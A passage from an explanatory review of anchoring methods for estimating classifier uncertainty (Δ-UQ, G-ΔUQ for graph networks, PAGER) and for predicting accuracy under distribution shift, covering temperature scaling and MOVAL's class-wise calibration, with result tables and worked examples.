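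For example, suppose that with five different anchors, the "giraffe" logits are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 for a photograph, and 4.0, 0.5, 3.0, −0.5 and 3.0 for a sketch. Both means are 2.0, but the standard deviation is 0.16 for the photograph and 1.90 for the sketch, because the sketch's score depends much more on the anchor.

Between 10 and 20 anchors are typically enough. The table compares the costs of the four methods.

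| Method | Networks to train | What varies | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $M$, by default 5 | Initial weights and data order | $M$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1, with dropout | Units set to zero | $T$ |
| Anchor ensemble | 1 per anchor | Constant subtracted from the inputs | 1 per network |
| Δ-UQ | 1, with anchoring | Anchor paired with the input | $K$, typically 10 to 20 |

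Δ-UQ takes little compute to train, but with 10 anchors it needs 10 forward passes for every sketch. In this form, it also can't be added to an ordinary classifier that is already trained. The owner would have to train a new one with six input channels, although a later variant applies anchoring at a hidden layer instead.

Using one network also reduces the variety of the outputs, because Δ-UQ trains that network to give consistent answers, whereas an anchor ensemble's networks train independently. Thiagarajan and colleagues found that enough variety remained. On the 20-point curve, the single network's uncertainty closely matched that of the 20 separate networks. It also shrank almost to zero as the training set grew from 5 to 200 points, as epistemic uncertainty should.

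### Results on ImageNet

Thiagarajan and colleagues trained an anchored ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It matched a standard ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.1% on ordinary test images, though they trained it for longer than usual.

The first test was outlier rejection. It again used AUROC to measure how well the uncertainty score separated clean images from "outliers", which were ImageNet images with the strongest level of Gaussian blur.

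The second test measured calibration on 16 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. Here, the uncertainty served to shrink the mean logits:

$$\mu_{\text{calib}} = \mu\,(1 - \bar\sigma),$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over the classes, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a two-class network gives logits of 3 and 1, its confidence is 88%. With $\bar\sigma = 0.5$ the logits fall to 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence to 73%. The predicted class never changes.

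The table gives the results of both tests. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution for each weight, and SVI-AvUC adds a calibration objective to its training.

| Method | AUROC, blurred against clean (%) | Average ECE on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 93.36 | 0.194 |
| Temperature scaling | 93.71 | 0.160 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.49 | 0.088 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.38 | 0.153 |
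| SVI | 96.40 | 0.119 |
| SVI-AvUC | not given | 0.054 |
| Δ-UQ | 97.49 | 0.044 |

Δ-UQ performed best in both tests, but its lead in outlier rejection is small and was measured on only one kind of blur. A method that detects blurred images also may not be able to predict which of them the network will misclassify.

The calibration result is more relevant to predicting accuracy, because when the ECE is low, the average confidence is close to the accuracy. To see which part of the method helped, Thiagarajan and colleagues used the same anchored network in three ways. With an all-zero anchor, so that the network received $[0, x]$, the ECE was 0.130. Averaging over several anchors reduced it to 0.110, and shrinking the logits by the uncertainty $\sigma$ reduced it to 0.044. The standard network had an ECE of 0.194, so anchored training alone reduced the ECE about as much as using $\sigma$ did.

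These tests don't show how much of that last step depends on $\sigma$ being high for the right images. Networks tend to be overconfident on badly corrupted images, so shrinking every image's logits by the same amount would probably help too, but the comparison doesn't include uniform shrinking.

The method did especially well with little training data. A separate experiment used a model's uncertainty to choose where to evaluate a function next, with the aim of finding its highest point in as few evaluations as possible. Δ-UQ had the best average score on all 20 test functions, ahead of Gaussian processes, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles. These functions had at most eight input dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in an image.

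### Does the uncertainty track the errors?

An accuracy estimator needs $\sigma$ to be high where the classifier is wrong. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2021) tested this in *Δ-UQ*, the preprint that introduced the method. They used CIFAR-10 images with the highest severity of impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, and measured how strongly the uncertainty correlated with the true error for different numbers of anchors. More anchors strengthened the correlation, but only up to a point.

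This result supports using around 10 anchors rather than hundreds. It is weaker evidence that so few are enough for predicting accuracy across datasets, because it covers only one corruption at one severity.

For regression, the preprint reports rank correlations between the uncertainty and the prediction error that range from 0.27 to 0.87 across nine public datasets, using random forests trained on 200 examples. According to the text, Δ-UQ gave better uncertainty estimates than the two competing methods in all cases, but in the printed correlations it ranked first on only four of the nine datasets. It was close behind on most of the others.

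To study where the anchors should come from, Anirudh and Thiagarajan used another task, separating CIFAR-10 images from the house numbers in SVHN. With 10 anchors from the CIFAR-10 training data, the AUROC was 93.39%, compared with 91.77% for a standard network and 92.70% for DUQ, another single-network method. The standard deviations over repeated runs were more than one point, so the lead over DUQ could be chance. They then replaced the anchors:

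- Noisy CIFAR-10 images made the results worse, and more so at higher noise levels.
- Pure random noise still gave a better result than DUQ.
- SVHN images worked about as well as CIFAR-10 images.

The good result with SVHN suggests that anchors could come from the unlabelled target data. The owner could then estimate the uncertainty of the sketches without access to the photographs. But it is unclear why pure noise works reasonably well if moderately noisy images do harm, and the preprint offers no explanation.

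Another explanation for why anchoring works is that a model classifying $x$ from $[c, x - c]$, where $c$ is the anchor, has to recover $x$ by adding the two parts, at least implicitly. This should be easy in regions with plenty of training data and less reliable elsewhere, so the errors in recovering $x$ change with the anchor and affect the output.

The preprint tested this idea by varying how hard $x$ is to recover, using decision trees on standard test functions. When the pair was $[c, x]$, the model could ignore the anchor, and the uncertainty was almost unrelated to the error, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12. With $[c, x - c]$, the correlations rose to between 0.31 and 0.53. Subtracting two anchors raised most of the correlations slightly further but made the predictions less accurate. Decision trees don't learn by gradient descent on weights and have no neural tangent kernel,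 so the kernel argument can't be the whole explanation.

The preprint also claims that $\sigma$ captures both kinds of uncertainty. In a small example with three classes, $\sigma$ was high where two classes overlapped with a third, even though the training data were dense there. The 2022 paper describes $\sigma$ as purely epistemic. The distinction may not matter for predicting accuracy, because a classifier makes mistakes for both reasons, but it means that a high $\sigma$ doesn't prove the data are unfamiliar.

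In *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) later used anchoring to give each input its own temperature. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, this can lower the classifier's confidence more on an unfamiliar image than on a typical one. They report state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar inputs on several benchmarks, without training on such inputs.

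### Shortcuts in anchored training

In *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2024) tested whether more varied anchors help, as they should if anchoring works because the network learns from many pairs of anchor and difference. They trained ResNet-18 networks with sets of 5 to 50,000 possible anchors and measured accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Anchoring improved accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point on average, but the gain hardly grew even when the set was thousands of times larger.

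Changing how the trained network uses anchors did not help either. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, accuracy was about the same whether the network used one anchor, averaged over 10, or searched for the best of 50. The search comes from Netanyahu and colleagues, who used anchored pairs to extrapolate in regression in 2023. Their method searches for an anchor that makes the difference $x - c$ similar to those in training, so it is meant to avoid the unfamiliar pairs that Δ-UQ relies on to reveal uncertainty.

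Narayanaswamy and colleagues think the problem is the number of pairs. A set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, but 200 passes through the data produce only 10 million, less than 1% of the total. They argue that the network may then learn a shortcut, ignoring the anchor and classifying the difference alone.

Different pairs of image and anchor can give the same difference. For example, a difference of 0.5 could come from an image pixel of 0.7 and an anchor pixel of 0.2, or from 0.9 and 0.4. But if we subtract a photograph of a house from one of a giraffe, the giraffe's outline is often still visible. A network could therefore classify many training images from the difference alone and still fail on unusual combinations of image and anchor.

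Such a shortcut could also make $\sigma$ misleading. If the network ignores the anchor in the first half of the pair, a new anchor still changes the difference, so the output may change even for a familiar image. If the network instead recovered $x$ perfectly, the output would be the same for every anchor, and $\sigma$ would be zero even on sketches that the network misclassifies. $\sigma$ is useful only if the network recovers familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

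### Reference masking

The proposed remedy, reference masking, trains the network not to trust the difference alone. In a share $\alpha$ of the batches, it replaces the anchor with zeros but leaves the difference unchanged:

$$[c,\; x - c] \;\to\; [0,\; x - c].$$

The target for these masked pairs is an equal probability for every class, instead of the label of $x$, so a network that classifies the difference alone would give a confident answer and incur a large loss. A masked pair differs from a pair with an actual zero anchor, which would be $[0, x]$ and keep the normal label.

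Narayanaswamy and colleagues masked a quarter of the batches on CIFAR and a fifth on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, masking a quarter raised accuracy on shifted images from 51.01% to 53.77%, while masking half raised it only to 52.61%. The table shows some of the main results, in percent. ViT-B/16 and SwinV2-B are transformers, a newer family of image networks.

| Network and test data | Standard training | Anchoring | Anchoring with masking |
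|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, severest corruptions | 58.72 | 59.82 | 67.26 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, severest corruptions | 34.13 | 34.79 | 38.66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, severest corruptions | 41.09 | 43.48 | 44.52 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet classes as sketches | 29.40 | 32.32 | 33.00 |
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet, severest corruptions | 41.87 | 43.80 | 45.19 |
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet classes as sketches | 31.91 | 33.42 | 33.34 |

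Masking clearly helps on corrupted CIFAR images. On ImageNet, most of the gain for these two transformers comes from anchoring itself, and on sketches masking adds little or nothing. This fits poorly with the proposed diagnosis, because the shortcut should be a bigger problem on ImageNet, where there are 1.3 million training images and training covers an even smaller share of the possible pairs.

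One possible reason is that the ImageNet networks also trained on heavily altered images, which may already discourage shortcuts. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, anchoring with masking beat standard training by about four points when the training images were altered in simple ways, but by only one point when they were altered with PixMix, a stronger method that mixes in complex patterns. The anchored transformers also trained for 330 passes through the data rather than 300, which may account for a small part of their advantage.

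The evidence for the shortcut is indirect. Masking improves accuracy, as expected if networks were relying on the difference alone, but training networks to give uncertain predictions for strange inputs might help for other reasons. A more direct test would be to replace an ordinary anchored network's anchors with zeros and measure how well it classifies images.

Masking also had mixed effects on detecting unfamiliar images. On NINCO, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet, ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 70.32% with masking, compared with 65.98% with standard training. But on three other datasets, SwinV2-S (a smaller version of SwinV2-B) did better with plain anchoring than with masking. Calibration errors on shifted ImageNet data fell only slightly, for example from 0.132 to 0.124 for SwinV2-B.

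None of these tests measured $\sigma$. Narayanaswamy and colleagues made their predictions with a single anchor, which gives no standard deviation. They detected unfamiliar images with a score calculated from the logits. Masking could make $\sigma$ more informative by removing the shortcut, or less informative by making the outputs more consistent across anchors.

The preprint, the two 2022 papers and the 2024 criticism also share two authors, so none is an independent check on the others. Netanyahu and colleagues are a separate group, but they used anchored pairs to improve predictions, not to measure uncertainty.

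## How is that uncertainty turned into a predicted accuracy?

Anchoring gives each sketch a standard deviation σ, but the owner wants a single accuracy for the whole archive. Averaging σ over the sketches doesn't give that accuracy, because σ measures how much the logits vary, which has no fixed relation to the share of wrong answers. Anirudh and Thiagarajan, who introduced Δ-UQ, co-wrote two papers that use anchoring to predict accuracy, one for images and one for graphs.

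### An estimator for distant targets

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Models Using Anchoring* (Narayanaswamy, Anirudh and colleagues, 2022) addresses shifts so large that earlier estimators fail. It argues that a reliable estimate has to capture how the source and target domains are related and how far apart they are. Anchoring suits this aim because it uses differences between inputs, and the difference between a sketch and a photograph already compares their two domains.

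The abstract says that the estimator predicts target accuracy directly, using anchoring and "pre-text encoding", a term it doesn't define. In machine learning, a pretext task is usually one whose answers come from the data, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. A network can learn such a task without class labels, so it could train on sketches as well as photographs. The abstract doesn't say which pretext task the estimator uses, if any, or how the encoding is used in the prediction.

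Another clue is that *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with three of the same authors, lists the estimator among methods that score a whole distribution, alongside those of Guillory and colleagues and of Deng and Zheng. It puts methods that judge single predictions in a separate group.

The experiments used PACS and synthetic shifts. According to the abstract, the accuracy estimates were well calibrated and better than those of existing baselines, but it doesn't name the baselines or give any errors. The result is hard to judge without them, because even a crude guess can do fairly well on PACS. For example, *Contrastive ACE* (2021) reports that networks trained with IRM scored 97.6% on photos, 85.7% on paintings, 79.3% on cartoons and 75.9% on sketches. Guessing the average, 84.6%, for every domain would give a mean absolute error of 7.0 points. An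 estimator with an error of six points would beat this guess but might barely distinguish the four domains. Networks trained on a single domain can lose far more accuracy, so an error of six points would be a better result for them.

### Adjusting the confidence and counting

*Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) describes in full how its method, G-ΔUQ, converts uncertainty into a predicted accuracy. G-ΔUQ extends Δ-UQ to networks that classify graphs, but the conversion works for any anchored classifier, including one for sketches.

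As in Δ-UQ, the network classifies each input with several anchors, and the method shrinks the mean output μ to μ(1 − σ). The adjusted confidence is the input's score. The owner then sets a threshold on held-out source data and counts the target scores above it, as in ATC.

Suppose the threshold is .70 and the network classifies two sketches with four anchors each. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table applies the adjustment directly to the network's confidence in its answer, whereas Δ-UQ applies it to the logits and then computes the probabilities.

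| Sketch | Confidence with each anchor | μ | σ | μ(1 − σ) | Counted as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .9, .7, .8, .6 | .75 | .129 | .653 | No |
| B | .76, .74, .75, .75 | .75 | .008 | .744 | Yes |

Both sketches have a mean confidence of .75, so a threshold of .70 on the mean alone would count both as correct. After the adjustment, only sketch B passes, and the predicted accuracy for the pair falls from 100% to 50%.

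The adjustment lowers the photographs' scores too, and the owner sets the threshold on those lowered scores. If σ were the same for every photograph and every sketch, all the scores in this simplified version would shrink by the same factor, as would the threshold, and the predicted accuracy would stay the same. The adjustment's effect therefore depends on whether σ is larger on the sketches than on the photographs.

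For example, suppose σ is .01 on every photograph, and the share of photographs with a mean confidence above .70 equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The threshold on the adjusted scores is then .70 × .99 = .693. If σ is .10 on every sketch, a sketch needs a mean confidence of at least .693 / .90 = .77 to reach that threshold. If 79 of 100 sketches have a mean confidence above .70 but only 60 are above .77, the adjustment lowers the predicted accuracy from 79% to 60%.

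This adjustment could correct some of the overestimates that DoC and ATC make when a network is as confident on sketches as on photographs. It helps only when the network's confidence varies with the anchor. If the network classifies a sketched horse as a giraffe with a confidence of .95 with every anchor, σ is zero and the mistake still counts as correct. The adjustment can also make the estimate too low, because a sketch that the network classifies correctly with every anchor may fall below the threshold if the confidence varies a lot.

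### Where to put the anchor in a graph network

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. A graph neural network starts with one vector for each node and updates it, layer by layer, using the vectors of neighbouring nodes, a process called message passing. A readout step then combines the node vectors into one vector for the graph, and a small final network, the head, turns that vector into class scores.

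Subtracting one image from another is easy because both have the same grid of pixels, but two graphs may have different numbers of nodes, and a node in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Subtracting the tables that record their edges would create connections that exist in neither graph. Trivedi and colleagues therefore subtract vectors, and try this at three points in the network.

To anchor at the input, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the node features of the training graphs and draw anchors from it. Each node gets its own anchor during training, but all nodes share one anchor in each pass at test time. Message passing mixes the anchors, so after three layers a node's vector depends on the anchors of all nodes up to three steps away. The simple distribution is meant to keep this randomness manageable.

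The formula for this version pairs the difference with the original features, $[X - C,\; X]$, while the pseudocode in a later version of the paper pairs it with the anchor, $[X - C,\; C]$. The choice could matter because a network given the original features can make predictions without using the anchor. In the Δ-UQ preprint's tests with decision trees, a pair that allowed this gave uncertainties almost unrelated to the errors.

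To anchor at a hidden layer, the method runs the first layers as usual, then anchors each node's vector with another node's vector from the same batch. By then, each vector also reflects the graph structure around its node. The layers before the anchor give the same output every time, so only the later layers add to the variation.

**At the readout.** The anchor is the vector $G_c$ of another whole graph, and the head receives

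$$[G - G_c,\; G_c].$$

This version also works with an already trained network. Trivedi and colleagues discard the old head, freeze the rest of the network (the backbone) and train only a new, anchored head. The owner of the sketches could in principle do the same with an image classifier, using its feature vectors in place of $G$, but these experiments cover only graphs.

Trivedi and colleagues suggest that uncertainty estimates can improve when only the head's output varies, because vectors deep in the network describe more meaningful features, and anchors that differ in such features may produce more informative variation. In a loosely parallel result, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that the disagreement between pre-trained networks roughly matched their error on most PACS shifts. These networks had differed at the start only in their last layer.

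The anchor's position made a large difference on D&D, a set of protein graphs. Trivedi and colleagues trained on the smaller half of the graphs, which averaged 144 nodes, and tested on the largest tenth, which averaged 746. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the large graphs for three kinds of graph network.

| Position of the anchor | GCN | GIN | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | 67.1 | 72.9 | 60.7 |
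| Layer 1 | 9.3 | 51.2 | 25.5 |
| Layer 2 | 10.0 | 64.9 | 45.5 |
| After the readout | 79.5 | 76.9 | 68.0 |

Anchoring after the readout gave the best result for all three networks. GCN with early anchoring scored only about 10%. Always choosing the more common training class would have scored 20%, because that class made up 65% of the training graphs but only 20% of the large ones. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 29 points for most entries. On the other three datasets in this test, the position of the anchoring mattered much less, and no position was always best.

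Anchoring at the readout also takes less computation, because the graph layers run once and only the small head runs ten times. Anchoring at the input repeats the whole network for each anchor. On a set of coloured digits, inference took 25.8 seconds with a plain network, 28.0 with anchoring at the readout, 59.4 with an ensemble of three networks and 181.5 with anchoring at the first layer. Freezing the backbone cut the time for one pass through the training data from 18.5 seconds to 8.6, not counting the time taken to train the backbone.

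### Results on the GOOD benchmark

The Graph Out-Of-Distribution (GOOD) benchmark provides graph datasets already divided into source and target. Trivedi and colleagues used four kinds of change: the colour of handwritten digits turned into graphs (CMNIST), the base structure of artificial graphs (Motif, basis), the size of those graphs (Motif, size) and the length of sentences turned into graphs (SST2). Each has a concept-shift and a covariate-shift version, making eight tests.

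The 2023 paper compared G-ΔUQ with deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and other baselines. All methods used the same thresholding rule, so they differed in the network and the confidence it produced. No method had the lowest error on every shift, but the version of G-ΔUQ with a frozen backbone had the lowest MAE on average. It did better than training the whole network with anchors.

Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024) revised the paper under the same title and reported the errors for the plain network and the two readout versions of G-ΔUQ. The table gives these errors in percentage points, and its last row is the average of the eight.

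| Shift | Plain network | Anchored from the start | Frozen backbone, anchored head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST colour, concept | 20.0 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| CMNIST colour, covariate | 51.0 | 49.3 | 38.7 |
| Motif basis, concept | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Motif basis, covariate | 57.0 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Motif size, concept | 32.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Motif size, covariate | 53.7 | 52.8 | 35.6 |
| SST2 length, concept | 11.7 | 12.4 | 11.4 |
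| SST2 length, covariate | 5.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Average | 29.5 | 28.8 | 24.7 |

Anchoring the network from the start lowered the average error by less than one point. According to the text, both anchored versions beat the plain network on seven of the eight shifts. The printed figures show this for the version with the frozen backbone, but the network anchored from the start beat the plain network on only six.

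Most of the frozen backbone's advantage comes from two covariate shifts, CMNIST colour and Motif size. On the other six, its average error was 20.6 points, compared with 21.9 for the plain network. The larger gain, 18 points on Motif size, is uncertain because the standard deviation over repeated runs was above 14 points for both networks.

The lower error on CMNIST may come from the classifier's higher accuracy rather than from a better estimator. The plain network's accuracy under the covariate shift was only 34.8%, so an average error of 51 points must come from overestimates, with predictions of roughly 86%. The frozen backbone with its new head was more accurate on this shift, which would reduce the error even if the predictions stayed the same.

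Anchoring did not help on the Motif basis covariate shift. When Trivedi and colleagues also tested whether confidence could separate shifted graphs from familiar ones on this dataset, the AUROC was 0.466 for the plain network, 0.328 for the one anchored from the start and 0.272 for the frozen backbone. A value below 0.5 means the networks tended to be more confident on the shifted graphs, so a threshold set on the source would accept too many of them. They suspect that the anchored networks' low values come from poor generalisation on this dataset combined with the randomness that anchoring adds. In the 2023 paper, they had suspected that G-ΔUQ relied on shortcuts because the dataset is so simple.

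If the estimates were too high, the 57-point error means the true accuracy was at most 43%, but the paper's calibration results give about 69% for the same kind of shift. The two tables label the dataset differently, so they may describe different networks.

Even the lowest average error, 24.7 points, is too large for deciding whether to trust a classifier. A classifier with a predicted accuracy of 80% could easily have a true accuracy of 55%. The estimates were useful on a few shifts, such as Motif basis with concept shift and SST2 with covariate shift, but the plain network's error was already below six points on both.

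Neither the 2023 paper nor its revision compares G-ΔUQ with the anchoring estimator for images, although the two methods share two authors. The revision describes its results as the first on predicting the accuracy of graph classifiers under shift, so there were no earlier figures for comparison.

### Errors that the anchors do not reveal

Thresholding μ(1 − σ) relies on σ being high where the network is wrong. PAGER, a method for networks that predict a number, is motivated by cases where this fails. In one example, the true function is $x^2$ except between about 2.25 and 3, where it drops by 20. In part of that range, the network has no training points and its predictions are wrong, but σ is low because the predictions vary little across anchors.

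PAGER adds a second check, called reverse anchoring. Normally a training example $r$ serves as the anchor and the network predicts the value for a new input $x$ from $[r,\; x - r]$. Reverse anchoring swaps the two, so that the network predicts the value for the training example from $[x,\; r - x]$. The correct answer $y_r$ is known, which makes it possible to measure an error without a label for $x$:

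$$\text{score}(x) = \max_{r}\,\bigl\lvert y_r - F([x,\; r - x])\bigr\rvert,$$

where $F$ is the network and the maximum runs over a sample of training examples, for instance 100. Suppose the correct value for one training example is 10. If the network predicts 10.2 with one new input as the anchor and 16 with another, the second input has disturbed a prediction that should have been easy, so its own prediction is suspect too.

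Thiagarajan and colleagues combine this score with σ to sort inputs into four levels of risk. On four simple test functions, they measured how often inputs in the two safer levels were among the fifth with the largest true errors. For one rapidly oscillating function, the rate was 11.8% with σ alone, 8.8% with the reverse score alone and 2.4% with both. On the function with the sudden drop, combining them helped much less, reducing the rate from 5.95% with σ alone to 5.61%. Another version of the score, which needs more computation, measures how far $x$ must move before the network recovers the known answer. It did better on two functions and worse on the other two.

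PAGER also points out that if the difference between an input and its anchor is unlike any in the training data, σ can become large everywhere and no longer show which predictions are worse. If this happened with the sketches, μ(1 − σ) would fall below the threshold for nearly all of them, and the predicted accuracy would be close to zero even if the network classified most of them correctly.

The risk levels cannot replace a predicted accuracy. PAGER calls σ low for the lowest quarter of the test inputs and high for the highest quarter, and divides the reverse score the same way. These groups stay the same size whether the network does well or badly overall, so they rank the inputs without showing how many the network gets wrong.

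### Is an anchored estimate post-hoc?

The abstract of the 2022 estimator describes its aim as "post-hoc estimation of generalization". Strictly, a post-hoc method takes an already trained classifier and leaves it unchanged. More loosely, the term could cover any method whose classifier needs no further training when new target data arrive.

Full anchoring is post-hoc only in the looser sense. Once the owner has an anchored network, they can estimate its accuracy on any number of archives without retraining it. But the anchored network has a different first layer from the original network and different weights throughout, so the estimate is of the anchored network's accuracy, not the original's.

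The anchored classifier and the original can differ in accuracy, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues found for image networks. On the large protein graphs, the GCN anchored after the readout is 12 points more accurate than the original GCN, so a perfect estimate of its accuracy would be too high for the original by the same amount.

Trivedi and colleagues present G-ΔUQ as a way to train networks and contrast it with post-hoc calibration, which only rescales a finished network's outputs. PAGER also changes the first layer and trains the network with anchors. It needs no labelled calibration data afterwards, but it can't assess a network trained without anchors.

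Replacing only the head leaves the backbone and its feature vectors unchanged, but the new head can classify those vectors differently. On the CMNIST concept shift, the plain network's accuracy was 89.66% on source data and 49.88% on target data. With the frozen backbone and an anchored head, it was 89.92% and 48.71%. These differences are small compared with the estimator's error of 19.2 points on this shift. They could be larger elsewhere, and two networks with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes.

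The owner can limit this difference without any labels. When the original classifier $h$ and the anchored one $h'$ give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ only through the inputs on which they disagree:

$$\lvert a_T(h) - a_T(h')\rvert \le d_T(h, h').$$

If the original and anchored networks disagree on four of 100 sketches, their accuracies differ by at most four points. An estimate that is ten points off for the anchored network is then at most 14 points off for the original. If they disagreed on 30 sketches, the bound would be too loose to be useful.

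The owner could also keep the old head for classifying and use the anchored head only to compute σ. The score would be the old head's confidence multiplied by 1 − σ, with the threshold set to match the original network's accuracy on the photographs. This would be strictly post-hoc, because the classifier under test would not change. However, σ would measure how much the anchored head's answers vary, and the old head could be wrong on sketches where those answers are stable. Trivedi and colleagues discarded the old head, so their results don't show how well this arrangement would work.

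## How are the predictions calibrated, and does the calibration survive the shift?

An anchored score such as μ(1 − σ) lowers the network's confidence where its outputs vary, but the formula doesn't ensure that the lowered scores equal the share of correct answers. Calibration adjusts the scores to match that share, at least on the data used to fit the adjustment.

### Why calibrated confidence gives the accuracy

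Let $C$ be 1 if the network classifies an input correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be its confidence. If the network is perfectly calibrated on the target, then $P_T(C = 1 \mid s = p) = p$ for every $p$, and

$$a_T = \mathbb{E}_T[C] = \mathbb{E}_T\bigl[\mathbb{E}_T[C \mid s]\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_T[s].$$

The expected accuracy therefore equals the expected confidence. In a finite archive, the accuracy and the average confidence still differ by chance. If errors on different sketches are independent, the standard deviation of this difference is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ sketches, or one percentage point for 2,500 sketches.

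This derivation needs calibration on the target, whereas the owner can only calibrate on the photographs. Let $c_S(p)$ and $c_T(p)$ be the shares of correct answers among source and target inputs with confidence $p$. If the network is calibrated on the source, $c_S(p) = p$, and the error of average confidence is

$$\mathbb{E}_T[s] - a_T = \mathbb{E}_T\bigl[c_S(s) - c_T(s)\bigr].$$

Confidence can be much lower on the sketches than on the photographs without causing any error, as long as 80% of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 are still correct.

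Covariate shift can break this condition. Suppose that half of the photographs with confidence 0.8 show an animal from the side and half show one from the front, and that the network is right on 95% of the side views and 65% of the front views. Its overall accuracy on these photographs is 80%, which matches its confidence. If the archive contains only front views, the accuracy at confidence 0.8 falls to 65%, even though the relation between images and labels has not changed.

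Label shift can also break calibration. Suppose horses and dogs are equally common in the source, and the network calls an animal a horse with a calibrated confidence of 0.8, or odds of four to one. If dogs are four times as common as horses in the archive, the odds fall to one to one, and only half of these predictions are correct.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which divides every logit $z_j$ by one constant $T$, gives class $j$ the probability

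$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j / T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k / T)}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) choose the temperature $T$ that brings the average confidence on held-out source data as close as possible to the accuracy on the same data.

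Suppose a network separates horses from dogs, and the winning logit is 3 higher than the other on every photograph. Its confidence is 95%, but its accuracy is only 80%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.16 reduces the gap to about 1.39 and the confidence to 80%. On the sketches the logits differ by 2, so the same temperature reduces the confidence from 88% to 72%. If the network gets only 55% of the sketches right, the estimated accuracy is still 17 points too high. Correcting it would take a temperature of about 10, but finding that value requires labelled sketches. It would also reduce the confidence on the photographs to 57%, far below the 80% accuracy.

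Li and colleagues measured how much temperature scaling helps on shifted data. They trained residual networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and tested each on 95 synthetic corruptions. Scaling cut the MAE of average confidence from 32.6 to 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and from 46.7 to 6.1 on CIFAR-100. They also trained a network to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion and tested it on seven collections from other institutions, where scaling cut the error only from 20.8 to 11.0 points.

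### Calibrating each class separately

A single temperature can leave opposite errors in different classes uncorrected. Suppose a network labels 800 held-out photographs as dogs with an average confidence of 90%, and 85% of these predictions are correct. It labels another 200 as giraffes with an average confidence of 70%, and 90% of these are correct. The overall confidence and accuracy are both 86%, so temperature scaling changes nothing. If the network then labels half of an archive as dogs and half as giraffes, with the same average confidence for each class, its overall confidence is 80%. But its accuracy is 87.5% if each class of prediction is correct as often as before.

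Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to make this kind of error, with too much confidence in common classes and too little in rare ones. MOVAL, the tool that Li and colleagues developed, therefore gives each predicted class its own temperature:

$$T_j^* = \arg\min_{T_j} \left| \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i = j} s_i(T_j) - \alpha_j \right|.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class of input $i$, $N_j$ is the number of held-out inputs that the network assigns to class $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the share of those assignments that are correct, and $s_i(T_j)$ is the confidence after scaling. MOVAL can also give each class its own correction in DoC or its own threshold in ATC.

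Separate temperatures hardly helped on their own. With ordinary confidence, the MAE rose from 6.5 to 7.1 points on CIFAR-10, fell from 6.1 to 5.8 on CIFAR-100, and stayed at about 11 on the skin lesions. Combining them with separate thresholds worked much better. Compared with ATC after ordinary temperature scaling, the combination reduced the MAE from 5.0 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, from 2.7 to 2.2 on CIFAR-100, and from 6.9 to 4.7 on the skin lesions.

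MOVAL's recommended version averages the calibrated probabilities from three methods, which can use different confidence scores. Its average error over the three tasks was 3.1 points, against 4.9 for the best existing method. Most of this gain comes from using separate temperatures and thresholds for each class, which alone gives an average error of 3.2 points. Li and colleagues chose a different combination of methods for each task and metric, so the ensemble might do worse on a new task.

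Class-wise calibration helps less with label shift. When the CIFAR-10 test data contained only the two rarest classes, it reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. A large error is likely in such a test because the share of, say, "giraffe" predictions that are correct depends on how common giraffes are, so a temperature fitted to the old share becomes inaccurate.

### Beyond accuracy

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. In a brain scan, a program that marks every point as healthy can be almost 100% accurate and miss every lesion. MOVAL also estimates sensitivity (the share of a class's members that the network finds), precision (the share of its predictions for a class that are correct) and the F1 score, which combines the two.

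The number of true members of a class is unknown, so MOVAL estimates it by adding up the probabilities. Suppose three sketches have "horse" probabilities of .9, .7 and .2, and the network labels the first two as horses. The expected number of horses is 1.8 among all three sketches and 1.6 among the two labelled as horses. The estimated sensitivity is 1.6/1.8, or 89%, and the estimated precision is 1.6/2, or 80%. The estimated F1 score is 2 × 1.6/(2 + 1.8), or 84%. MOVAL fits a separate set of calibration parameters for each metric, so that the estimate matches the true value on held-out source data.

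Li and colleagues tested this on scans where a network outlined parts of the heart, the prostate or brain lesions. The real shifts came from other hospitals or scanners, and they created the synthetic shifts by altering source images. The table gives the MAE of the estimated F1 score in percentage points. The first three columns of results use ordinary confidence.

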